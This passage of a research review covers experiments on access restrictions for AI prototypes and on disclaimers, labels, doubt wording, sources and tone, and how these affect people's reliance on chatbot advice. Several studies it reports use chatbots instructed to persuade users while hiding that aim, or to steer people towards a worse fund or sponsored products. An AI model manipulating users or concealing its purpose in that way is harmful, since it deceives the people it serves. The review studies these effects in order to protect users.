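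Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and today's models are much more capable. They might ask for missing details and explain their suggestions more clearly. The researchers were unsure whether higher scores on medical tests would help real users, and finding out would require repeating the experiment with newer models. Also, participants were imagining an illness, so people with real symptoms may behave differently.

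The experiment strongly supports restricted testing with ordinary people before a public launch. Participants faced little risk because the illnesses were invented, and paying them £2.25 each cost about £2,900 in total. New York could have tested MyCity this way, with volunteers playing landlords and shopkeepers.

### What restriction costs

Restricting access means that fewer people look for faults. Members of the public quickly found Delphi's answer on genocide, while the Boston team had only a hundred supervised conversations to learn from.

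Outsiders also have to rely more on the developer's account. Google's parent company funded the Boston study, and many of its authors worked for Google. The hospital's ethics committee approved the study, the researchers registered their plan in advance, and the hospital's physicians supervised the chats and rated the results. These were real checks, but independent researchers cannot test AMIE on their own cases, just as mathematicians could not test OpenAI's private mathematics model.

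Meta made a similar argument about language models generally when it released LLaMA, saying that restricted access had "limited researchers’ ability to understand how and why" such models work and had slowed progress on bias and misinformation. That was a reasonable case for sharing LLaMA with researchers, but it fits awkwardly with Meta's decision to approve them one at a time, which meant Meta had to decide who counted as a researcher.

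Restricting access also distributes the benefits unevenly. Participants in the Boston study needed a suitable computer, an account on the clinic's website and English as their primary language. These conditions made supervision easier, but they excluded some of the people who find it hardest to get medical advice and whose conversations might have revealed different errors. If a prototype works well, the people left out also have to wait longer for it.

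None of these cases compares open and restricted release of the same prototype at the same time. The LLaMA leak comes closest, because it made weights meant for approved researchers available to anyone. Measuring its effect would require counts of errors found and harms caused before and after 3 March. Even then, it would be hard to separate LLaMA's effects from those of other models that appeared in the same weeks.

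The available evidence suggests that restricted access is much better suited to catching errors and preventing misreading than to stopping misuse of weights that outsiders already have. It is most justified when a wrong answer could injure someone and a supervisor can step in, as in Boston. It is less justified for a system like Delphi, where most visitors had little to lose from a silly verdict and their questions were valuable.

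A developer can preserve some outside criticism without opening a prototype to everyone. OpenAI gave outside institutions the full GPT-2 while the public had only smaller versions, and the institutions' findings included uncomfortable ones about propaganda. Google could do something similar with AMIE by giving independent doctors and researchers accounts on its servers and letting them test it with invented patients and publish any failures they find.

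## Experiments on disclaimers, warnings and AI labels

A public demo cannot have a physician watching every conversation, as AMIE's Boston study did, so its makers usually add a notice instead. Researchers have tested these notices by showing them to some people and not to others. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes mostly had little effect. More specific notices worked better, such as one revealing that a chatbot had instructions to change people's minds, or one naming the cases a program usually gets wrong.

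Blanchard and colleagues reviewed this research in June 2026 and concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures to add and have the weakest and most mixed effects. They also found that few studies look at what happens between the warning and the decision. All 18 studies they compared examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. So when a warning fails, it is usually unclear whether people overlooked it, doubted the answer but didn't check it, or checked it and missed the error. A bigger banner might help people who overlooked the warning, but it wouldn't help those who checked the answer and missed the error.

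### Warnings that the AI can make mistakes

The notice on ChatGPT's website is probably the most widely seen disclaimer of this kind. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and they could change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning with the feedback: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

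The paper's title overstates this result. The students gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people had given to advice in earlier experiments, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce, as Kiyak and colleagues acknowledge. The estimate is also imprecise. Given its margin of error, students who saw the warning may have changed their diagnosis anywhere from roughly 8% to 32% of the time. Because the researchers had written every case to fit both diagnoses, the trial could not show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice.

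A German experiment with 508 adults, run in October 2023, tested a disclaimer on a chatbot that gave health advice. Participants imagined that a friend wanted to know whether sunscreen containing nanoparticles was safe, then read a chat between a user and a fictional chatbot, ChatAI. Before the chat, some participants read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. This disclaimer had no reliable effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Their ratings were much more closely related to their existing attitudes to chatbots.

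More than half of the participants (55%) failed a check on whether they remembered being told about the chatbot's sources. The disclaimer still had no reliable effect when the researchers excluded those people, so inattention alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Everything ChatAI said about sunscreen was true, so a disclaimer that made people disbelieve it would have left them worse informed. The experiment is good evidence that people can read a disclaimer without changing their opinion of a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have accepted a false answer.

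In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues had ChatGPT write a misleading, one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. In the first of two experiments, 603 Americans read either this article or an unrelated one, then rated their agreement with statements about the theory. People who had read the misleading article agreed more, and naming ChatGPT rather than a human author in the byline made no reliable difference.

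One group saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article. The disclaimer did not reliably change their trust in AI or their agreement with the theory. Another group first read a 174-word explanation of why AI text can be biased or false. The explanation reduced their trust in AI-generated information but did not reliably reduce the article's influence on them. People can apparently become more wary of AI in general and still be influenced by a particular AI text. With only about 100 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

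In the second experiment, which brought the total to 1,223 people, a correction after the article reduced its influence, but only the correction and the advance explanation together removed it entirely. A correction is rarely possible for a demo, because someone first has to know that the answer is wrong.

### Two disclaimers that may have helped

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured two kinds of mistake, following bad advice and rejecting good advice. They recruited 400 people online to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right about half the time.

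One group saw the same disclaimer after every piece of advice. It began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For two other groups, the researchers changed the advice itself, either by highlighting the words the model was least certain of or by giving the reasoning without the answer. The table shows the results for the logic questions, excluding cases where the participant already agreed with the advice.

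| Version of the advice | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed good and bad advice equally often. All three changes reduced over-reliance on advice in the logic questions, but only the disclaimer reliably improved the ratio. Leaving out the answer and highlighting seem to have made people follow both good and bad advice less often, though the drop for good advice could be due to chance.

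This success is surprising, because one would expect a notice that was the same on every answer to lower reliance across the board. One possible explanation is that a logic question contains everything needed to check the answer, so people can act on a reminder to verify. The jar results fit this explanation, because nobody could count the hidden beans and the disclaimer did not reliably improve the ratio there. But people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who did not, which is hard to reconcile with more careful checking.

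The success may also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons of this kind without adjusting for how many they made, so about two would have looked reliable even if nothing had worked. Eight did, which suggests that some of the effects are real. The improved ratio is one of the weaker results, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. The disclaimer also didn't reliably improve participants' final scores.

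The disclaimer changed what people did on the logic questions but did not reliably lower their ratings of the advice's accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues describe this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but the disclaimer results, if anything, suggest the opposite.

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 computer science students at a Canadian university access to a GPT-4 tutor for a databases course assignment in 2024. Students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor handled this question badly. Students lost an average of 0.10 of a mark out of 1 after using it, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

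For about half the students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check the information. These students' marks fell by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.14 for the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). They also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because the reminders led them to explain their problem in more detail.

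The tutor was so often unhelpful on this question that ignoring it for any reason would have protected students' marks. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reminders helped them distinguish good advice from bad. Still, the conditions favoured a disclaimer, because it appeared inside the conversation, the tutor wrote a new one each time, and the students had lecture slides to check against and marks at stake.

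Many of the students instead wanted the tutor to be reliable or to make its answers easier to verify, for example by citing the textbook. One wanted a guarantee that any exam mistakes the tutor caused would be blamed on the tutor, "not on me".

### Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a notice about what the chatbot was instructed to do. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policy proposals. Its instructions were to argue for the proposal with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Participants knew the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, and they rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the chat.

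The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One saw no label. Another saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. All three groups used the same chatbot.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
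|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of the AI label smaller than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter, and their data ruled out anything larger. This is stronger evidence than a mere failure to detect an effect. Poor visibility doesn't explain the result, since 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it. The label gave them no new information, because 98% or 99% of participants in all three groups said they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

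Participants learned something new from the instructions. Those who read them reported arguing back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative. They stayed engaged, writing slightly more messages than the unlabelled group. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported tougher penalties for it. A campaign would therefore have a good reason not to publish such a notice voluntarily. The experiment didn't test the parts of the instructions separately, so it can't show whether people reacted mainly to the attempt at persuasion, the method or the order to conceal it.

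A less detailed warning can also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Chatbots tried to change participants' views on housing policy in one experiment and on one of fifteen political questions in the other. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

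Across both experiments, the warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. The absolute effect was small. The views of people who saw no warning moved by about eight points out of 100, and the warnings reduced that movement by about two points when the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages. The effect was similar across topics and between factual and emotional appeals.

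Orchinik and Rand's warnings did not reliably reduce trust in generative AI, whereas Spearing and colleagues' explanation reduced trust but not the text's influence. This is another sign that trust ratings are a poor measure of whether a notice protects people. The results may differ because of what people were told. Spearing and colleagues faulted the AI's data and its inability to tell accurate information from inaccurate, while Orchinik and Rand warned that a model might be arguing for one side. The experiments also differed in size and in whether people read an article or held a conversation, so the reason for the contrast is uncertain.

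Both persuasion studies relied mostly on what people reported about their own views. Someone who has just read that a chatbot may try to persuade them might report a smaller change of view to avoid looking gullible. Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment partly addresses this, because its overall score included a real choice about which of two charities should receive money.

### Telling people where a system fails

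A warning can be specific by naming a fault, such as one-sided arguments, or by saying which answers are likely to have that fault. Orchinik and Rand's general warning named a fault. In their second experiment, it reduced the change in views by 3.2 points. A longer version that also said which position the chatbot would argue for reduced the change by 3.5 points, but the two reductions did not differ reliably. Naming the fault may have been enough, since people who expect a one-sided argument can look for what it leaves out, whereas "ChatGPT can make mistakes" gives them nothing specific to look for.

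*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested notices that identified cases where an AI was less reliable. The 225 participants had to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had help from an AI, and some had the AI together with notices about its weak points. The researchers told everyone with the AI that it was 90% accurate, but 10 of the 30 items each person saw came from two groups on which it did much worse. The notices appeared beside those items and gave the AI's accuracy for that type. A similar notice for a spam filter might say that the filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time.

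The notices helped people catch the AI's errors on the items that carried a notice, and led them to rely on the AI more for the others. Both effects could improve accuracy. Because a notice on ten items implies that the other twenty are safer, this pattern is much closer to appropriate reliance than a general fall in trust. As in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, people's ratings of trust hardly changed.

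Cabrera and colleagues found that the benefits depended on whether people would have noticed the errors anyway and whether they could supply the right answer once they knew the AI was wrong. For example, someone who can't tell two species of bird apart gains little from learning that the AI confuses them. Each version of each task had only 25 participants. The people without notices were also at an unusual disadvantage, because they had heard that the AI was 90% accurate and then saw many items on which its accuracy was lower.

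The method requires makers to know where their system fails, as Galactica's researchers knew about its invented references. Makers could then fix the fault instead of describing it, but Cabrera and colleagues point out that fixes can be slow and expensive and often cause other faults. They recommend keeping such notices short, limiting them to common or serious failures, and telling users when and how to override the system.

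It is uncertain how much a better notice can achieve. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* summarises studies in which people first read a brief explanation of how AI produces text and why it can be wrong. The explanations reduced the credibility of false information by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. Assuming a typical spread of ratings, an average reader who saw the explanation would find the false text about as credible as a reader between the 33rd and 43rd percentiles of those who did not. The effects of labels varied far more, depending on their design, wording, timing and source, and some labels backfired.

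### From a persuasive chatbot to a wrong one

Delphi, Galactica and MyCity gave bad answers, but nobody had instructed them to win an argument, so a notice saying that such a demo was trying to persuade its users would be false. A truthful notice could instead disclose something else that users don't know and that changes how they should read the answers, as Delphi's later notice about its survey of crowdworkers did. No experiment has tested whether disclosing such facts works as well as revealing an intention to persuade. It may work less well, because people resent manipulation, and an honest mistake may not put them on guard in the same way.

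The persuasion experiments also treat any reduction in persuasion as a success. This makes sense if the aim is to limit a hidden campaign's influence, but some of the chatbots' arguments may have been good. Users of a demo that gives advice need to reject its wrong answers and follow its right ones. In the earlier invented example, users of a system that was right 70 times out of 100 responded appropriately 66 times without a disclaimer. If a warning halved how often they followed its answers, they would follow 30 right answers and reject 18 wrong ones, so they would respond appropriately only 48 times. Orchinik and Rand likewise want future research to look for ways to make people more discerning instead of more skeptical in general.

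People who ask for advice are also less able to resist it. Participants in the persuasion experiments had given an opinion on the issue before the chat, and political questions usually have familiar arguments on both sides. A shopkeeper who asks whether an employer may take a share of workers' tips may have no opinion or counterarguments. A warning can make the shopkeeper doubt the answer, but the shopkeeper still won't know the law. Orchinik and Rand caution that their results may differ for conversations that change factual beliefs instead of political attitudes.

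Moral advice is a closer match, because people usually already have a view and there may be no agreed right answer. A notice that makes them think of objections could protect their independence even if nobody can say whether their final view is correct. That would be harder with a bare verdict like Delphi's.

The findings that seem most likely to apply to public demos are that AI labels didn't help and that notices naming a system's faults did. People who visit a page to try an AI already know that it is an AI, whether or not it has instructions to persuade them. Like most demos, the systems Cabrera and colleagues tested made mistakes but had no instructions to persuade. Notices describing those mistakes helped, although the tasks were classification and not conversation. To find out whether such notices work for a chatbot, researchers could show people right and wrong answers from the same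 demo with no notice, a general disclaimer or a notice naming the fault, then count how often people accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

### What happens when people see a warning every day

Habituation means that people stop responding to a warning after seeing it many times, especially when nothing bad has followed. Cabrera and colleagues cite earlier evidence of habituation to other kinds of alerts, which was one reason they recommended so few notices. Habituation is a serious worry for chatbots because a frequent user may see the same disclaimer thousands of times, usually beside an answer that causes no trouble.

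The experiments provide little evidence on how quickly AI notices lose their effect with repetition. Bo and colleagues' participants saw the disclaimer on only four pieces of advice, and the researchers suggest that it may work best for new or occasional users. The classroom study covered a single assignment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their successful notice may weaken with repetition. Both predictions are reasonable, but none of the researchers followed the same people for long enough to test them.

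However, habituation may already have influenced the results. Anyone who used ChatGPT before joining an experiment had probably seen its disclaimer, including people in the group that was shown no warning. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw no AI label wrongly remembered seeing one. An experiment with experienced users mostly measures the effect of one more warning, which may be close to zero even if the earliest warnings helped.

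Visitors are less likely to get used to the notice on a demo that most people visit once, such as Delphi, but they may still skip it if it looks like every other notice. Makers of a chatbot that people use every day could show warnings only on answers with a known risk. Bo and colleagues suggest inserting them only when error rates are particularly high. This would keep the warnings rare, but an answer without one might then look safer than it is.

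### Disclaimers that make a system look honest

A disclaimer might make an AI seem more trustworthy, as admitting fallibility can for a person, but the evidence for this is thin. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short passages about finance, medicine and AI, some with disclaimers and some without. In written comments, some participants took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

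Such comments show that the reaction exists, but not how common it is or whether it outweighs the caution that other readers feel. Todkar did not report a rise in trust when passages carried a disclaimer, so the ratings don't settle the matter. The survey also asked people to rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The average was between 3.23 and 3.40 among people who had seen a disclaimer, depending on its position and type, and 3.12 among people who had seen none, so many of the latter reported being influenced by a disclaimer they had not seen.

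Banners above the passages about AI scored 3.11 for influence, almost the same as no disclaimer, and Todkar also infers from this that people had learned to ignore banners. The survey did not record whether people looked at the banners or how often they had seen similar ones. The results suggest a useful experiment but only weakly support the claim that disclaimers cause overconfidence.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

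Some chatbots periodically tell users that they are not human, and laws in New York and California require such reminders. They are meant to make people less attached to a chatbot by reminding them that it has no feelings. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper that disputes that this works. Its authors are Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at that university, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University.

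They support part of their argument with several studies showing that people in relationships with chatbots know their companion is not human and become attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and they don't expect it to judge or tease them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results fit this part of the argument, since the AI label they tested gave people information they already had and did not change how warmly they felt towards the chatbot.

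The claim that reminders cause harm is more speculative. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that an isolated person may feel even more alone when told that their only source of support is not human. They fear that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They base this on research into how some users feel sad that a companion is not human, and on the last message of a young person who died. They did not test reminders on isolated users, and the message does not show that a reminder played a part in the death.

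The average results from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment don't refute the concern either, because a label can make no difference to 1,500 people discussing public policy and still hurt a few people who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely. The concern applies to advice demos as well as companion apps, since people in distress may also turn to advice demos, as some did to Tessa.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not want to abolish reminders. They think reminders may be less harmful in conversations that are not emotionally intense, and that researchers need to find out when a chatbot should pause the reminders. They also want studies of how the wording of reminders affects users and whether reminders change emotional dependence at all (Michigan State University, 2026).

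## Experiments on how the answer is worded and who is said to give it

Besides putting a notice beside an answer, makers can change the answer itself by making it sound less certain, adding reasons or links, or attributing it to a different adviser. In the experiments so far, changing the named adviser made little difference to how often people took the advice. Expressions of doubt and links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, though that evidence comes from factual questions, not moral ones.

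### Moral advice from ChatGPT or from a person

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They started a new conversation each time and changed only the wording of the question. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it, and the researchers kept three of each.

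A week later they recruited 1,851 people in the US. Each person read one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. Most people approve of the diversion and disapprove of the push. Before judging the case themselves, participants read one of the six answers. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT, described as an AI-powered chatbot, or to a moral adviser.

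The advice influenced judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Knowing that the adviser was ChatGPT did little to reduce this influence. In the switch version, the advice had practically the same effect whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. In the bridge version, the moral adviser seemed somewhat more influential, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

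Asked whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% of participants said yes. Many of them were probably right, since the advice would often have matched their existing view. But the judgments participants thought they would have made alone depended on which answer they had read, in both versions and with both advisers, which should not have happened if they could discount the advice accurately. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

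These results come from 767 people, 41% of those who took part. The researchers had planned in advance to exclude anyone who could not afterwards identify both the advice and the adviser. This rule makes sense in a study of how the source matters, but it leaves only the more attentive participants. It also weakens the comparison, because people who remembered reading ChatGPT's advice may differ from people who remembered reading a moral adviser's. The exclusions matter to anyone designing a demo, because more than half the participants misidentified the advice or the adviser in a study that took about five minutes.

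*AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) summarises three earlier experiments by the same team, with about 1,600 people who had to choose between friendship and duty. In one, the researchers told participants that an algorithm based its advice on convicted criminals. The algorithm was still as influential as an impartial human adviser. This casts doubt on the idea that a specific notice protects people, because this notice was very specific. Participants may have followed the advice because friendship and duty are both respectable choices, so nothing in the advice itself looked criminal.

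*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday choices between self-interest and helping others, which are closer than trolley problems to what someone might ask a chatbot. The first study attributed advice written by a language model either to the model or to a human philosopher. Participants rated the human as more trustworthy but found both equally persuasive.

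In the second study, participants used a real language model that the researchers had altered to give either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. They then read its advice on the moral dilemmas. The model's earlier performance did not affect how persuasive they found it. This suggests that a demo's silly answers, such as Delphi's view of pancakes, may not teach visitors to be careful about its later verdicts.

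Other researchers have found AI and human advisers similarly persuasive. Wolff's doctoral dissertation reports no meaningful difference between them across four studies of moral advice. Ikeda found similar results in two studies with 1,925 people, reported in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024). However, advice had no effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, and neither did advice to take a small reward immediately. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, whether the advice came from an expert or from ChatGPT.

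### Verdicts without reasons

In *Justification optional* (2026), Krügel and colleagues tested whether people respond to the arguments in advice, given that the adviser's identity matters so little. The 1,269 participants received advice with or without an ethical justification, again from either a chatbot or a moral adviser. They accepted the advice as readily without the justification as with it, whichever adviser gave it.

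The researchers suggest that advice offers people an easy escape from a dilemma. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Participants may have taken the advice as a hint about which answer the researchers expected, and changing one's mind about an imaginary trolley has no real consequences. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, which involved real money, an AI's advice made no reliable difference.

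Landes and colleagues got a similar result in their third study, in which a chatbot gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons for its advice. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, but absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. Apparently, people checked whether the advice seemed acceptable but did not weigh the argument closely.

A bare verdict like Delphi's easily passes that kind of check because it contains no reasoning that could look absurd. Adding reasons to a moral judgment demo would probably not make its good verdicts more persuasive, but it might help visitors reject some of the worst ones. That would work only if the model's reasons for a bad verdict sounded bad, and a model that writes well could make them sound sensible.

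### Admitting doubt in the answer

An expression of doubt can appear in one answer and not in the next, unlike a standing disclaimer. In *I’m Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of wording with 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong.

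For two of those groups, half of the AI's answers opened with an expression of doubt. One group saw first-person wording, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the answer was identical. The table shows the researchers' estimated averages.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Wanted to use the system (out of 5) |
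|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") changed both in the same direction, but by amounts that could be chance. The two groups did not differ reliably on either measure, so this does not establish that first-person wording works better. First-person doubt did make people less willing to use the system than impersonal doubt did. A company that needs regular users therefore has a reason to avoid first-person doubt, even though there is better evidence that it reduces agreement and raises accuracy.

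The expressions of doubt seem to have helped by prompting people to look for answers elsewhere. They could not have helped by identifying wrong answers, because the researchers had assigned them at random. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. People without the AI nearly always searched, and they scored at least as well as any group that had it. Because the AI was wrong half the time, almost anything that made people rely on it less would have raised their scores. With a more accurate system, random doubt would also lead people to disregard many correct answers.

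Ideally, a model would express doubt only when its answer was likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that language models' expressions of confidence and doubt were a poor guide to the accuracy of their answers. Developers would have to fix that before users could rely on "I'm not sure" to decide which answers to check.

Wording can have a much larger effect when people have little other information. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) meassured how often people relied on answers to trivia questions when the answers opened with different phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The plain "I would answer it's" also got 68%. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so only the large differences are informative.

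Microsoft includes first-person doubt in its design guidance as a way to reduce over-reliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with their system's actual users.

### Explanations and links to sources

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people answers to hard factual questions from a fictional model called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The last column of the table is the average of right answers followed and wrong answers rejected.

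| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The improvement was modest, and people shown sources still followed more than two thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so people would probably follow fewer wrong answers on easier ones.

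Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. It answered yes to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave the country's population as about 213 million, roughly half the continent's total of about 430 million. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted the answer, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the contradictions arose naturally, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

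Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked on a source. Participants rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers when they clicked on a source, 24.2% when they had sources but did not click, and 19.5% when they had no sources. The sources may not fully explain the 37.0% rate, because people who click on links may be more careful anyway.

Several participants wrote that links made an answer more credible. That did little harm here, because the links mostly led to accurate and relevant pages. A demo that invents its sources, as Galactica did, could gain the same credibility, and only the minority of users who try to open the sources would be likely to notice.

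### A warm tone

The tone of an answer can also affect agreement. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Some used a neutral chatbot, while others used a warm one that gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further.

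When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.03). The researchers emphasise this result, but the estimated effect when the chatbot was right was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, not especially when it is wrong.

Warmth had no reliable effect on people's accuracy. This is consistent with more agreement on wrong answers, because each question had three wrong options, and someone who switches from one of them to the chatbot's wrong answer scores no worse. The two versions also differed less than their names suggest. Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 and the warm one 5.66 on a seven-point scale of warmth.

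Participants were free to check the answers, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. 82 people consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who generally trusted chatbots more checked less, but neither the chatbot's tone nor whether its answer was right reliably predicted who would check. So checking habits may vary far more between a demo's visitors than they would with any change of tone.

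### An adviser with something to sell

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether people would be warier of a chatbot they thought belonged to their bank. Participants chose between two virtual funds that tracked the same index. One charged a lower fee on each payment, and the other charged a lower fee on the final value.

In an example with invented fees, fund A takes £1 from each payment and 4% at the end, while fund B takes £4 and 1%. From a £50 payment, A leaves £49 × 0.96 = £47.04 before any growth, and B leaves £46 × 0.99 = £45.54. From a £200 payment, A leaves £191.04 and B leaves £194.04. The index multiplies both funds' figures by the same amount, so once someone has decided how much to invest, one fund is better whatever the market does, but it is hard to see at a glance which one.

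A neutrally presented chatbot instructed to promote the better fund raised the share of people who chose that fund by 23.6 percentage points. It lowered that share by 29.3 points when instructed to promote the worse fund. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's own, and disclosing that the bank had a financial interest, made no detectable difference. Human advisers on commission also steered people in both directions, but less effectively.

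In the bank version, the bank's name might have increased trust while its financial interest reduced it. These effects could have cancelled out, so the experiment cannot show that an institution's name has no effect. It is also only loosely comparable to MyCity and Tessa, because neither New York nor NEDA stood to earn a commission from bad advice.

By contrast, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved its influence on political views. Investors may have found it harder to act on their suspicions because they still had to work out the fees. Greubel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which persuasive chatbots led people to choose sponsored products. Disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

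### Choosing a demo's name, verb and verdict

None of these experiments compared a grand name with a plain one on the same demo. The closest evidence is that ChatGPT, a human philosopher and an algorithm based on criminals each influenced people about as much as the advisers they were compared with. If this holds for names too, a duller name for Delphi might have softened the press coverage without making visitors much less likely to accept a verdict. But a name also affects who visits a demo and what they ask it, which these experiments could not measure because they assigned participants to an adviser.

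Kim and colleagues (2024) describe a closer test of the verb, in which Zhang and colleagues varied whether a program called ShapeBot "thinks" or "knows" the answer, and whether it used "I" or its own name. Both choices affected how much people relied on the program, so AI2 had some reason to expect that changing Delphi's "says" to "speculates" would matter.

Any claim that "speculates" works on moral verdicts is still an extrapolation. Delphi used the verb for every answer, so the verb could not distinguish doubtful answers from the rest. In the medical experiment, doubt seems to have helped because people could look up the facts. A visitor who doubts Delphi's verdict that ignoring a friend's call is rude can ask another friend, but cannot look up the correct answer.

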